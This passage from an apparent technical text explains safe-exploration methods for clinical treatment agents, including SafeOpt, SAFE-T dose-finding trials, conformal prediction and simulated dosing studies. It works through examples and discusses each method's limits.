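Suppose Mrs Adler's clinic fully trusts only level 4 at the start. It could let the agent begin there and add higher levels to the safe set once her responses make them look safe. This would shrink the restriction gap as the programme goes on. But the safe set would depend on a statistical model of levels she hasn't tried, and a mistake in that model could harm her.

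Some methods widen the safe set for a patient based on that patient's own earlier sessions. In a dose-finding trial, however, each patient usually receives a single dose, and the results from earlier patients determine which doses later patients may receive.

### Predicting an untried level

The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives every option a best estimate of its outcome and a standard deviation. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) defines it as treating the outcomes of any set of options as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the outcomes of two options vary together, which is usually less the further apart the options are.

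Let a higher score mean a safer session, and suppose that before any data the model gives every level a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mrs Adler then scores 1.0 at level 4. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the correlation between levels falls from 0.88 for neighbours to 0.14 for levels four steps apart, the model predicts:

| Level | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
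|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

One session has reduced the model's uncertainty a fair amount at level 5 and almost not at all at level 8. These reductions depend on the kernel, which is an assumption. If her heart responds very differently at levels 4 and 5, the standard deviation of 0.61 is too small.

### SafeOpt and StageOpt

SafeOpt is an algorithm from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs a starting set of options known to be safe, a safety threshold $h$, and a limit $L$ on how fast the safety score can change from one option to the next. An untried option $a'$ joins the safe set if some option $a$ already in the set satisfies

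$$\ell_t(a)-L\,d(a,a')\ge h$$

where $\ell_t(a)$ is the lower end of the model's confidence interval for $a$ and $d$ is the distance between the two options.

Suppose scores below 0 are unsafe and $L$ is 2 points per level. If the lower bound at level 4 is 5, level 6 must score at least 5 − 4 = 1, so it is admitted. Level 7 might score −1, so it is not. Once sessions at level 6 raise the lower bound there to 3, level 7 must score at least 1 and is admitted. But if the score can actually fall by 4 points per level, level 6 might have scored −3 when the agent first tried it.

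Within the safe set, SafeOpt identifies the options that might be the best and those that might help to widen the set, then tries the one whose effect is most uncertain. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every option it tries is safe and, after enough trials, it finds nearly the best option it can safely reach. If an unsafe region separates two safe ones, the agent may never cross it. This matters little for exercise intensity, where risk presumably rises with effort, but it could matter for patterns of electrical stimulation.

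*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first widens the safe set and then looks for the best option inside it. StageOpt models safety and benefit separately, so a patient's comfort and her grip strength don't have to be measured on the same scale. In simulations with 625 options and 100 trials, it widened the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good option sooner. The paper also reports using it to choose spinal stimulation patterns for one paralysed patient.

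The safety guarantee applies from the first trial, but the guarantee of finding a good option takes effect only after too many trials to be useful. With ten reachable levels, a noise variance of 0.25, an accuracy of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, SafeOpt's formula gives more than 100 billion trials. StageOpt's theorem uses tighter confidence bounds, but with comparable inputs it still gives about 12,000 trials to finish widening the set. These are worst-case figures. The simulations did well with 100 trials, so the evidence that these methods learn quickly enough comes from experiments rather than the theorems.

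The safety guarantee relies on confidence intervals that depend on a constant $B$, which limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and nobody knows $B$ for a real patient. Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, notes that working versions of SafeOpt typically replace the proven intervals with rules of thumb that invalidate the guarantee. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), experiments with a wrong value of $B$ led to significant safety violations, and methods that rely on $B$ cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice.

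Fiedler proposes a version that relies on the slope limit $L$ instead of $B$. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that $L$ and the size of the noise are also unknown, and estimates $B$ from the data, with a proof of safety. The slope limit looks like the better choice for a clinic, because a cardiologist can at least reason about how fast a heart's response might change with effort. She can also deliberately set it too high to be cautious. With an $L$ of 4, for example, the lower bound of 5 at level 4 would admit only level 5.

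Both algorithms also assume that the patient doesn't change. Each new confidence interval has to lie inside the previous one, so the safe set can grow but never shrink. Level 7 stays in Mrs Adler's safe set even if she falls ill in week six. Berkenkamp and colleagues relax the requirement for nested intervals in a more practical version of SafeOpt, but a clinic would still need a rule for discarding old sessions that no longer describe her.

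### Blending in a known treatment

Another way to start from a safe option is to mix a little of something new into it. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, assume a treatment whose average outcome is at least $b_0$ and a safety threshold $b$ slightly below that. They call the difference between the two an exploration budget. If the new ingredient might have an average outcome as low as $w$, its share $\rho$ of the blend must satisfy

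$$(1-\rho)\,b_0+\rho\,w\ge b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho\le\frac{b_0-b}{b_0-w}$$

Suppose the known treatment is worth 6, the threshold is 5.5 and the new ingredient's worst case is 1. The new ingredient can then make up 10 per cent of the blend. If later results raise the worst case to 4, the share can rise to 25 per cent. Once the results show with enough confidence that the blend the algorithm currently ranks best clears the threshold, the algorithm can use that blend directly. The algorithm's expected regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}\log T$, close to the best possible rate.

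The threshold applies at every decision. Earlier methods, known as conservative bandits, constrain only the running total of results, so good results in fifty patients could offset a very poor treatment for the fifty-first.

The method's weak point is its linearity assumption, that a blend's average outcome is the weighted average of its ingredients' outcomes. This assumption fails when two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together. The threshold also applies to average outcomes, so a treatment can meet it and still cause a rare serious harm.

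### SAFE-T step by step

Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants*, bring several of these ideas into early drug trials with a method called SAFE-T. Each patient belongs to a subgroup recorded at entry, such as men or women, and receives one dose. The investigators then record whether she had a toxic reaction and whether the drug worked. The subgroup is all that SAFE-T uses from the baseline assessment. In the main simulations, a trial has 51 patients and runs as follows:

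1. The first three patients receive the lowest dose, which the investigators presume to be safe.
2. After that, a patient may receive any dose that her subgroup has already tried, or the next dose up.
3. A Gaussian process estimates the toxicity of each dose in each subgroup. It can share information between subgroups while allowing their toxicity curves to differ.
4. A safety test removes every dose that is too toxic or too uncertain for her subgroup.
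5. Up to patient 15, SAFE-T explores. It gives the highest dose that passes the test if the subgroup hasn't tried it yet, and otherwise the dose whose toxicity is most uncertain.
6. From patient 16, it chooses among the doses that pass according to how much they might improve efficacy.
7. If no dose passes, the patient receives the lowest dose as a fallback action. After a set number of such cases, the trial stops early.

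The model estimates toxicity on a latent scale that runs from minus to plus infinity, and the normal distribution function $\Phi$ converts a latent value into a probability. For a dose $d$ in subgroup $s$, with latent mean $\mu_s(d)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s(d)$, the safety test is

$$\mu_s(d)+\nu\,\sigma_s(d)\le\Phi^{-1}(\tau),\qquad \nu=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\delta}{n}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the highest acceptable toxicity, $\delta$ the total chance of error, and $n$ the number of patients after the initial group.

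With a 30 per cent toxicity limit, a total error of 0.05 and 50 patients, each patient gets an error allowance of 0.001. The multiplier $\nu$ is then about 3.09, and the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(0.3)$ is about −0.52. Consider a dose with a latent mean of −1.8, which corresponds to a toxicity of 3.6 per cent:

| Standard deviation | Mean plus 3.09 standard deviations | As a probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
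| 0.35 | −0.72 | 24% | passes |
| 0.50 | −0.26 | 40% | fails |

The best estimate is the same in both rows and far below the limit, so uncertainty alone can exclude a dose.

If the model is right, the chance that any of the 50 patients receives a dose above the limit is at most about 5 per cent. The figure is approximate because the proof approximates the model's uncertainty with a normal distribution. The guarantee covers only the doses given, so patients can still have toxic reactions. A dose with a toxicity of exactly 30 per cent counts as safe, and if all 50 patients received it, 15 would have a toxic reaction on average. In the harm bound, $h$ would be 0.3. That may be tolerable for a cancer drug, but not for an exercise programme.

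### How strict the test can afford to be

A strict test requires many patients. Suppose that before the trial every toxicity rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After $m$ patients with no toxic reaction, the chance that a dose's true toxicity exceeds 30 per cent is $0.7^{m+1}$, which falls below 0.001 only after 19 patients. Without data from other doses or a more optimistic starting assumption, 19 of 51 patients would have to take the lowest dose before even that dose passed. Chien and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of the initial group. The bound is 9 for the same limits and a prior variance of 1, but they note that meeting it doesn't ensure that any dose passes.

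The simulations use a multiplier of 0.2 instead. Under the model, a dose that only just passes then has a 42 per cent chance of being too toxic. In the simple calculation above, two harmless results would be enough. This much looser criterion makes a 51-patient trial workable, but it means the simulations don't test the 5 per cent guarantee.

### SAFE-T in simulated trials

Chien and colleagues built 18 scenarios with two equally common subgroups and simulated 100 trials in each. In some, toxicity differs between the subgroups. In others, efficacy levels off or declines at high doses, or every dose is too toxic. They compared SAFE-T with three other methods:

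- The *3+3 design* treats three patients at a dose and moves up if none has a toxic reaction. If one does, it treats three more at the same dose, and more than one reaction among the six rules the dose out. A dose with 30 per cent toxicity gets through these rules about half the time.
- The *continual reassessment method* (CRM) fits a single toxicity curve to all patients and updates it as results come in.
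- *C3T* is a bandit algorithm that fits a separate toxicity curve to each subgroup.

SAFE-T had the lowest or a comparable rate of wrong dose recommendations in 16 of the 18 scenarios, and the fewest or a comparable number of safety violations in 16. A violation means a patient received a dose above the toxicity limit, whether or not she had a reaction. The 3+3 design was safer in some scenarios, but it often stopped too early to find a good dose.

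Part of SAFE-T's accuracy comes from how it picks the final dose. The 3+3 design and CRM recommend the highest tolerable dose, which is a mistake when efficacy levels off. SAFE-T uses a score that weighs toxicity $p_T$ against efficacy $p_E$:

$$U=1-\left[\left(\frac{p_T}{\tau_T}\right)^{q}+\left(\frac{1-p_E}{1-\tau_E}\right)^{q}\right]^{1/q}$$

where $\tau_T$ is the toxicity limit, $\tau_E$ the lowest acceptable efficacy, and $q$ a number that reflects the clinicians' preferences. With both limits at 30 per cent and $q=2$, a dose with 10 per cent toxicity and 60 per cent efficacy scores 0.34. A higher dose with 25 per cent toxicity and 65 per cent efficacy scores only 0.03. When Chien and colleagues made SAFE-T recommend the highest safe dose instead, its errors increased in most scenarios.

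A further experiment, with 201 patients per trial, varied the share of patients in the subgroup more prone to toxicity from 15 to 85 per cent. SAFE-T kept violations low in both subgroups throughout. The 3+3 design and CRM gave the more sensitive subgroup unsafe doses far more often. C3T did slightly better than those two, but it gave the sensitive subgroup notably more unsafe doses when that subgroup was small, as women might be in a trial that enrolled mostly men.

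When the simulated trials grew from 51 to 537 patients, SAFE-T's dose recommendations kept improving, while those of C3T and the 3+3 design did not. (CRM was too slow to include.)

The method did worse with a single model for all patients, especially on safety differences between subgroups. But two entirely separate models did about as well as the one that shares information between subgroups, so there is little evidence that sharing helps. Dropping the exploration stage made trials slightly safer but their final recommendations less accurate. Patients who help to widen the safe set take on some extra risk, while most of the benefit goes to patients treated later.

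The results were least reassuring in four additional scenarios where SAFE-T could choose any dose in a continuous range. In one, nobody received an unsafe dose, but in another, 21 per cent of one subgroup and 26 per cent of the other did. Chien and colleagues also tuned SAFE-T's settings by hand and used the same ones in all 18 scenarios. If they tuned them on those scenarios, the general comparison overstates how well SAFE-T performs.

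### C3T and SDF-Bayes

The C3T algorithm, from *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020), gives every dose once to each subgroup before it starts choosing doses. Chien and colleagues object that this initial round is unsafe and that no real trial could use it.

The simulated trial in the C3T paper supports this. It has three subgroups, six doses and a toxicity limit of 35 per cent. The top dose is too toxic for all three subgroups and the second-highest for two of them, so 5 of the 18 patients in the initial round receive an unsafe dose, with toxicities of 45 or 60 per cent. The average toxicity over all 18 is 21 per cent. C3T's safety constraint limits the average within each subgroup, and the initial round satisfies it in all three. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "safe" means. Chien and colleagues want every dose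 to be below the limit, which is also what a safe set for an individual patient requires.

Apart from that round, C3T did well in its own tests. With 400 patients, it recommended the wrong dose 4.7 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the 3+3 design. Its toxicity per patient was 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for 3+3, but its efficacy was much higher. It achieved these results partly by turning patients away when treating more people from their subgroup would have added little information. Chien and colleagues switched that feature off in their comparison because recruiting patients is difficult in real trials, which seems fair, but it means they tested a weaker version. The initial round also takes up a larger share of patients in a small trial. With two subgroups and six doses, it would use 12 of 51.

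Three of C3T's designers also worked on *SDF-Bayes* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a method for combinations of two drugs that doesn't try every dose first. Although it appeared before the objection, it shows that the initial round of trying every dose is avoidable. The method starts from prior knowledge about the separate drugs and from laboratory and animal studies. For each patient, the algorithm finds the combination most likely to have the target toxicity and uses it only if the total toxicity so far is low enough to allow it.

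This rule also limits average toxicity across patients, so unused allowance carries over to later ones. Suppose the target is 30 per cent with a margin of 5 points, and ten patients have received combinations whose toxicity the model puts at 20 per cent at most. The allowance for 11 patients is 11 × 0.35 = 3.85 toxic reactions. The first ten account for at most 2, which leaves at least 1.85 for the next patient. No combination can have a toxicity probability above 1, so the check excludes nothing for that patient. Only the algorithm's preference for combinations near the target then protects the patient, and that protection depends on the model being right.

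### The starting dose and the subgroup

All the methods that start from a safe option assume that it is safe. If the lowest dose causes a toxic reaction in 40 per cent of patients, there is a 22 per cent chance that none of the first three patients has one. Stopping a trial early can limit the harm. In the scenario where every dose was too toxic, SAFE-T ended trials early and so exposed fewer patients than the other methods did.

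Mrs Adler's starting level would still come from her exercise test, so assessment error remains. Widening the set adds a second chance of error, $\delta$, so the harm bound becomes $e+\delta+Th$. But $e$ should be smaller, because a clinic is less likely to be wrong about level 4 alone than about levels 1 to 6 together. If starting with level 4 reduces $e$ from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a widening set keeps the bound within the fixed set's 8 per cent only if $\delta$ is at most 1.5 per cent. With the usual $\delta$ of 5 per cent, the bound is 11.5 per cent.

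These methods are also harder to use when the harm is rare. A drug trial can learn from yes/no toxicity results because it tolerates toxicity rates around 30 per cent. A clinic that wants to keep the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm below 1 in 1,000 would need thousands of uneventful sessions at each level to confirm it. The clinic would instead have to widen the set using a continuous warning sign, such as changes on the electrocardiogram, and know how well that sign predicts the dangerous rhythm.

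A trial can also define its subgroups by the wrong characteristic. Suppose a dose is toxic for 5 per cent of women with healthy kidneys and 45 per cent of women with poor kidney function, and the trial enrols equal numbers of each. The average for women is 25 per cent, so the dose meets a 30 per cent limit. More data won't correct this, because the average is accurate. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-T works only for differences investigators can anticipate before the trial.

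### Individual characteristics and conformal prediction

Dividing patients into more subgroups leaves less data in each. Five yes/no characteristics make 32 subgroups, so a trial of 51 patients would have fewer than two per subgroup on average. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use a kernel that compares external conditions, or contexts, as well as options. They applied it to flying robots, but a context could also be a patient's age, kidney function and exercise test. The model multiplies the two similarities. If two doses have a similarity of 0.8 and two patients have a similarity of 0.5, the combined similarity is 0.4, and the model uses this value to decide how much one patient's result at one dose should affect its prediction for the other patient at the other dose. This avoids sharp boundaries between subgroups, but someone still has to choose which characteristics to include and how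 much weight to give each. Personalised dose-finding is an active topic, and *Bayesian Optimization for Dose Finding with Two Agents* (2026) cites earlier designs for drug combinations.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right. It makes predictions for a set of past patients, measures the errors, and uses them to set the width of the interval for the next patient. With 99 past patients, a 95 per cent interval extends as far from the prediction as the 95th smallest error. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of how much medication patients will need. In principle, a clinic could use the same method to build a safe set, admitting only doses whose whole predicted range of side effects is acceptable.

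However, the guarantee is an average over patients. If intervals are right 95 per cent of the time for the 90 per cent of patients who are robust, they could be right only 45 per cent of the time for the frail 10 per cent and the overall figure would still be 90 per cent. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) describes the same problem within a single patient's radiotherapy plan. Overall coverage stayed close to the intended level, but good coverage elsewhere could hide poor coverage of a vulnerable organ. Requiring correct intervals at every point in the body made them much wider.

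The guarantee also requires past and future patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the statistics, as *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) explains. An adaptive agent undermines this requirement because it picks each dose based on earlier results. The patients who reach level 7 are those who did well at level 6, so errors measured at the lower levels may be a poor guide to what happens at level 7.

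## Simulated patients: how limits affect what an agent learns

A simulator replaces the patient with equations that turn each treatment into a new state. A researcher can run the same simulated patient through the same course twice, once with the safe set and once without it, and keep the random events identical. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the limit on that patient. A clinic can't make this comparison because it can treat Mrs Adler with the safe set or without it, but not both. The effect would also be hard to detect in a trial. If a limit lowers the average result by 0.3 points per session and patients' averages vary with a standard deviation of 2, a trial needs about 700 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A simulator can also show what the excluded options would have done, which a clinic could not ethically test.

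### Givinostat: a table of permitted doses

Polycythaemia vera is a chronic blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many red cells, white cells and platelets. The experimental drug givinostat slows this production, but too high a dose pushes the counts too low. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to set the dose for simulated patients. The patients came from a pharmacokinetic–pharmacodynamic model, a set of equations for how the body handles a drug and how the drug acts on the body. Earlier work had fitted this model to clinical data.

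The aim was a complete response, which required platelets between 150 and 400 billion per litre, white cells between 4 and 10 billion per litre, and red cells making up less than 45 per cent of blood volume, all at the same time. Toxicity counted as severe if platelets fell below 75 billion per litre or white cells below 3 billion per litre, and as moderate if either count fell between those values and the normal range.

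There are seven doses, from 50 to 200 mg a day in steps of 25, and a treatment cycle normally lasts 28 days. The agent's options depend on the patient's blood counts and last dose:

| Patient's state | Permitted doses |
|---|---|
| Start of treatment | any of the seven |
| No toxicity | same dose, one step up or one step down |
| Moderate toxicity on 75 mg or more | same dose, one step up or one step down |
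| Moderate toxicity on 50 mg | none for 14 days |
| Recovered after a stop for moderate toxicity | 0 or 50 mg |
| Severe toxicity | none for 14 days |
| Recovering after a stop for severe toxicity | 0, or any dose up to the one that preceded the stop |

This is an action mask, but it depends on the patient's current state rather than a baseline assessment. The reference policy was the protocol planned for a late-stage trial of the drug, which starts everyone at 100 mg and adjusts the dose by fixed rules. Unlike the protocol, the agent could start at any dose, change the dose even when all the counts were in range, and choose among several doses when restarting after severe toxicity.

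One agent learned a single set of rules for all patients. At first, it scored 0 out of 66 points for any cycle that ended in severe toxicity, so it favoured low doses, which rarely caused severe toxicity but often failed to bring the counts into range. De Carlo and colleagues then reduced the penalty, and the response rate rose. On ten new groups of 98 virtual patients, the agent achieved a complete response in 77 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the clinical protocol. But 40 per cent of its patients had severe toxicity at least once, compared with 14 per cent under the protocol.

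Most of these episodes came early in treatment, because the agent started patients on 150 or 200 mg. The mask limited how fast the dose could change but not the starting dose, which a baseline assessment could have capped. The one-step rule also slows dose reductions. Going from 200 to 100 mg takes four changes, so the patient doesn't reach 100 mg until the fifth cycle unless severe toxicity forces a stop first.

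De Carlo and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each of 98 patients. On those same patients, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | Clinical protocol | Shared agent | Individual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe toxicity | 12% | 44% | 0% |
| Median days to a stable response | 105 | 99 | 47 |
| Median share of days in complete response | 53% | 51% | 76% |

After eight months, 93 per cent of patients with individual agents had a complete response, compared with 75 to 79 per cent under the other two approaches.

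All the agents worked under the same mask, so it can't explain the difference between 44 per cent and zero. The individual agents kept the strict penalty and, probably more important, each had a perfect model of its patient. An agent could give its patient 200 mg in training, see the platelets collapse, and start again. The patient then responded the same way in the test, because the simulation had no random variation and the agent knew every parameter from the first day. The zero is therefore better read as what dosing could achieve with perfect knowledge than as a forecast. De Carlo and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They say that in practice each agent would need retraining as data on its patient came in, and that training the 98 individual agents and the shared one took weeks.

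The study did not include agents without the mask, so its results don't show how much toxicity the mask prevented or whether it kept any patient from responding. Running the same agents with all seven doses available in every cycle would be enough to find out.

### Weak effects and the edges of the safe set

A limit can also change which permitted options an agent tries. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) studied this for electrical brain stimulation. Bayesian optimisation is the general method behind SafeOpt. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses the model's estimates and uncertainty to pick the next setting.

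Its usual applications are much less noisy than brain research. In 42 studies of stimulation and drugs, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found an average effect of 0.42 within-person standard deviations of the outcome, and about a third of the effects were below 0.2. Typical effects are probably weaker, because the review included only statistically significant results and took the largest when a study reported several measurements of the same outcome. About 11 trials at one setting are enough to put the average two standard errors from zero if the effect is 0.6, but an effect of 0.1 requires 400 trials.

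The agent had 1,200 trials with each simulated patient, spread over eight sessions, to search a range of current strengths and pulse lengths. The patient's response varied smoothly across this range, falling to zero where there was no stimulation and at a safety boundary that differed from patient to patient.

Standard methods tried the edges of the permitted region far too often. Settings at the edge have tested neighbours only on the inside, so the model's estimates are less certain there than in the middle. A strong treatment effect soon draws the search towards good settings, but when the effect is weak, the estimates differ little and the method chooses mainly by uncertainty, which favours the edges. The best standard method found a setting with 70 per cent of the greatest possible benefit at an effect size of 0.2, but only 22 per cent at 0.1. Runs with more edge sampling had worse results,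 although edge sampling accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in performance.

Edge sampling is also a safety problem. The patient receives no stimulation at the lower edges and the strongest stimulation the limit allows at the safety boundary. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge gave the learner the exact boundary, so their simulations include no errors in its position. If a real patient's boundary were set slightly too high, a learner that kept returning to it would repeatedly stimulate above the safe level.

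The shape of the boundary matters too. Tolerance depends largely on electrical charge, which is current multiplied by pulse length. A patient who tolerates up to 40 nanocoulombs per pulse can have 500 microamps for 80 microseconds or 200 microamps for 200 microseconds. Separate caps of 500 microamps and 200 microseconds would allow pulses of up to 100 nanocoulombs. Caps of 200 microamps and 200 microseconds would be safe but would exclude the first setting. A boundary based on charge avoids both problems, but it still has to be set for each patient because people differ in how much stimulation they tolerate.

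Dastin-van Rijn and Widge stretched the permitted region mathematically so that the curved safety boundary became the edge of a rectangle, and they used a kernel that sets the model's uncertainty to zero along every edge. This removed the incentive to explore there. At an effect size of 0.1, the best result rose from 22 to 70 per cent of the possible benefit. Averaged over all effect sizes, it rose from 7 to 65 per cent early in the search. They tested the two corrections together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

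These gains depend partly on how the simulation was built, because the new kernel assumes no benefit at the edges and the simulated response was zero at the safety boundary. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that the kernel can't find a best setting that lies on an edge. This could be a serious fault for Mrs Adler, because the kernel would steer the agent away from level 6, which may be her best permitted level.

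### How a safe set goes stale between checks

An option can be safe when the agent chooses it but become unsafe before the next check. Suppose a patient on an insulin infusion has a blood glucose of 180 mg/dL, falling by 1 mg/dL every minute, and the lower limit is 70. If her glucose keeps falling at that rate, it will be 170 after ten minutes and 60, below the limit, after two hours. Whether the infusion rate belongs in her safe set therefore depends on when her glucose is next checked.

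Agents often learn the wrong timing from their training data. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had sorted irregularly timed hospital records into equal time intervals. In real intensive care records, staff typically raised insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If both events fall in the same four-hour interval, the processed data can show the insulin change before the high reading that prompted it.

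Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. An agent simulating a competent clinician generated the training data, and three learning algorithms trained on either the original timings or resampled versions. Every agent trained on data resampled to four-hour intervals did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60 per cent worse than agents trained on the original timings.

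Another version of the data split each decision into ten-minute steps. An agent trained on this version learns as if it could correct its dose every ten minutes, but in the trial a dose could run for two hours. This mismatch is the closest parallel to a stale safe set, but it can't fully explain the agents' poor results, because they also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues attribute this to small errors that compound over many more decisions. The study didn't test limits on actions, so applying its findings to safe sets is an inference.

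Frost and colleagues also found that off-policy evaluation, the usual check before deployment, can miss the problem. This method estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under a different one. When they applied it to data in two- or four-hour intervals, it predicted that the agents' results would be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated clinician's, but those agents at best matched the clinician.

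Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, propose tightening the limit at each contact by enough to cover the time until the next one. Let $g(x)\le 0$ mean that a patient in state $x$ is safe. At a contact where her state is $x_k$, the treatment must satisfy

$$g(x_k)+L\left(\frac{e^{|\lambda|\Delta}-1}{|\lambda|}\,b+\gamma\,e^{|\lambda|\Delta}\,\overline{W}\right)\le 0$$

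Here $\Delta$ is the time to the next contact, $b$ is the patient's initial rate of drift under the treatment, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which a deviation compounds. $\overline{W}$ is a cautious estimate of the random disturbances that build up over the interval, $\gamma$ is the patient's sensitivity to them, and $L$ is a limit on how fast $g$ can change as the patient's state changes.

In the insulin example, suppose drift lowers glucose by at most 1 per minute and disturbances lower it by at most 0.2 per minute, with no feedback ($\lambda=0$, where the fraction becomes $\Delta$). If the next check is in ten minutes, the margin is 12, so glucose must be at least 82 now. If the next check is in two hours, the margin is 144, so glucose must be at least 214. A patient at 180 can continue at this rate if someone checks her within about 91 minutes. If deviations grow by 1 per cent per minute,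 the drift part of the two-hour margin rises from 120 to 232.

Wang and colleagues prove that meeting the tightened limit at each contact keeps the patient safe throughout the course with high probability. To keep the overall risk below $\alpha$ with at most $K$ contacts, the error allowance at each contact must be at most $\alpha/(2K)$. The 2 accounts for two possible failures in each interval: the tightened limit may not hold, or the disturbances may exceed the estimate. For a 5 per cent risk and eight contacts, the allowance is 0.31 per cent.

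Their method lets the agent choose when the next contact happens as well as the treatment. They tested it on a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose blood lactate had to stay below 8.5 mmol/L. Two of the four learning algorithms they used enforce a safety constraint and two do not. The share of safe runs, with eight contacts, was:

| Algorithm | Equally spaced contacts | Agent chooses contact times |
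|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SAC, no constraint | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| CPO, constraint | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| PCPO, constraint | 4.6% | 99.6% |

This is close to the comparison missing from the givinostat study, since the same patient is treated with and without a limit. However, the limit here applies to lactate, not to a list of treatments. Neither the constraint nor flexible timing was enough alone. With flexible timing, the constrained agents also had slightly better organ-failure scores than the unconstrained ones, so the limit did not visibly reduce the benefit of treatment.

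The 100 per cent safety figure comes from a model of one representative patient and counts safety only from hour 20 onwards. The experiments used a constant safety margin instead of the formula, and the theory doesn't cover harm while the agent is still learning. The lactate limit is also very loose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality, yet average lactate under the "100 per cent safe" agent was 6.2.

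A set fixed at baseline is the extreme case, because its margin has to cover the whole programme. Mrs Adler's 60 sessions would take 20 weeks at three a week. If her ischaemia threshold could fall by one beat a week, the clinic's ten-beat margin would run out at level 6 after ten weeks, and she would need another exercise test before then.

### Agents that carry out the assessment

In the examples so far, someone else has assessed the patient before the agent acts. A conversational agent may have to gather the information itself. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model to ask for findings one at a time and then commit to an action. The three tasks were reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of blood-thinning treatment.

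The reward was the value of the final action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Because a program generated the cases, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best sequence of questions. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best policy was to ask for four findings and then start emergency treatment. After training on this reward, the agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment.

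They then tried adding credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The scores below exclude that credit:

| Task and training | Questions per case | Average score | Score in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, before reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pain, outcome reward only | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Pain, with credit for questions | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
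| Prescriptions, before reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Prescriptions, outcome reward only | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Prescriptions, with credit for questions | 1.6 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

In both tasks, rewarding only the outcome raised the average score but lowered the score in high-risk cases. Most patients do well with a short assessment, so skipping questions raises the average. Giving the agent credit for asking questions helped in the pain task but barely helped in the prescription task, where the agent had learned a careful procedure from examples and then lost it.

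The high-risk figures are uncertain because only 2 of the 60 pain cases and 7 of the 60 prescription cases were high-risk. The 35 moderate-risk pain cases give better evidence. Averaged over three training runs, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible result in 38 per cent of these cases with the outcome reward and in 67 per cent with added credit.

The amount of credit also needs tuning. In the blood-thinner task, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 on the scale Murphy and Saenz used, and the credit was this reduction multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.03, the credit was about 0.01, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking, and the agent asked 1.2 questions per case. With a weight of 0.1, the credit just exceeded the penalty, and the agent asked 2.7 questions, close to the ideal 2.8. With a weight of 0.2, it asked 4.1.

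The main implication for safe sets is that an agent rewarded for outcomes shouldn't decide how thoroughly to assess the patient. If it skips a question that would have revealed a contraindication, the safe set is wrong from the start, and $e$ in the harm bound rises. A designer could instead mask every treatment until the required findings are available. Murphy and Saenz didn't test such a rule, but results from another of their methods suggest it could lead to unnecessary questions. When they trained information-gathering separately from the final decision, the number of questions in the pain task rose to between 4.4 and 5.0, and the agent questioned low-risk patients far more than necessary.

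### Harms outside the model

A simulation tests a limit only against the harms that its makers modelled. The givinostat model contains only three blood measures, so it would not show heart damage if the drug caused it. The simulated patients in the stimulation study cannot have seizures, however much current they receive. In Murphy and Saenz's simulated cases, each finding is either present or absent, answers are always correct, and no clinical expert has validated the values assigned to each action. The simulated trials of SAFE-T contain only the toxicity curves that its designers wrote.

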